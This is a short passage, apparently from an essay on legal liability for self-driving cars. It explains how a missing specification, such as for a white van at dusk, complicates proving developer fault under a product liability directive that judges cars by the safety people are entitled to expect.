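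The semantic gap makes the other two gaps worse. If no specification covers a white van at dusk, it is harder to show that a developer departed from one. A court can still compensate the victim without a complete specification, because the directive requires it to judge the car by the safety people are entitled to expect. Blame is harder to assign, because someone has to decide what the developers should have foreseen, and a presumption about the product doesn't settle that.
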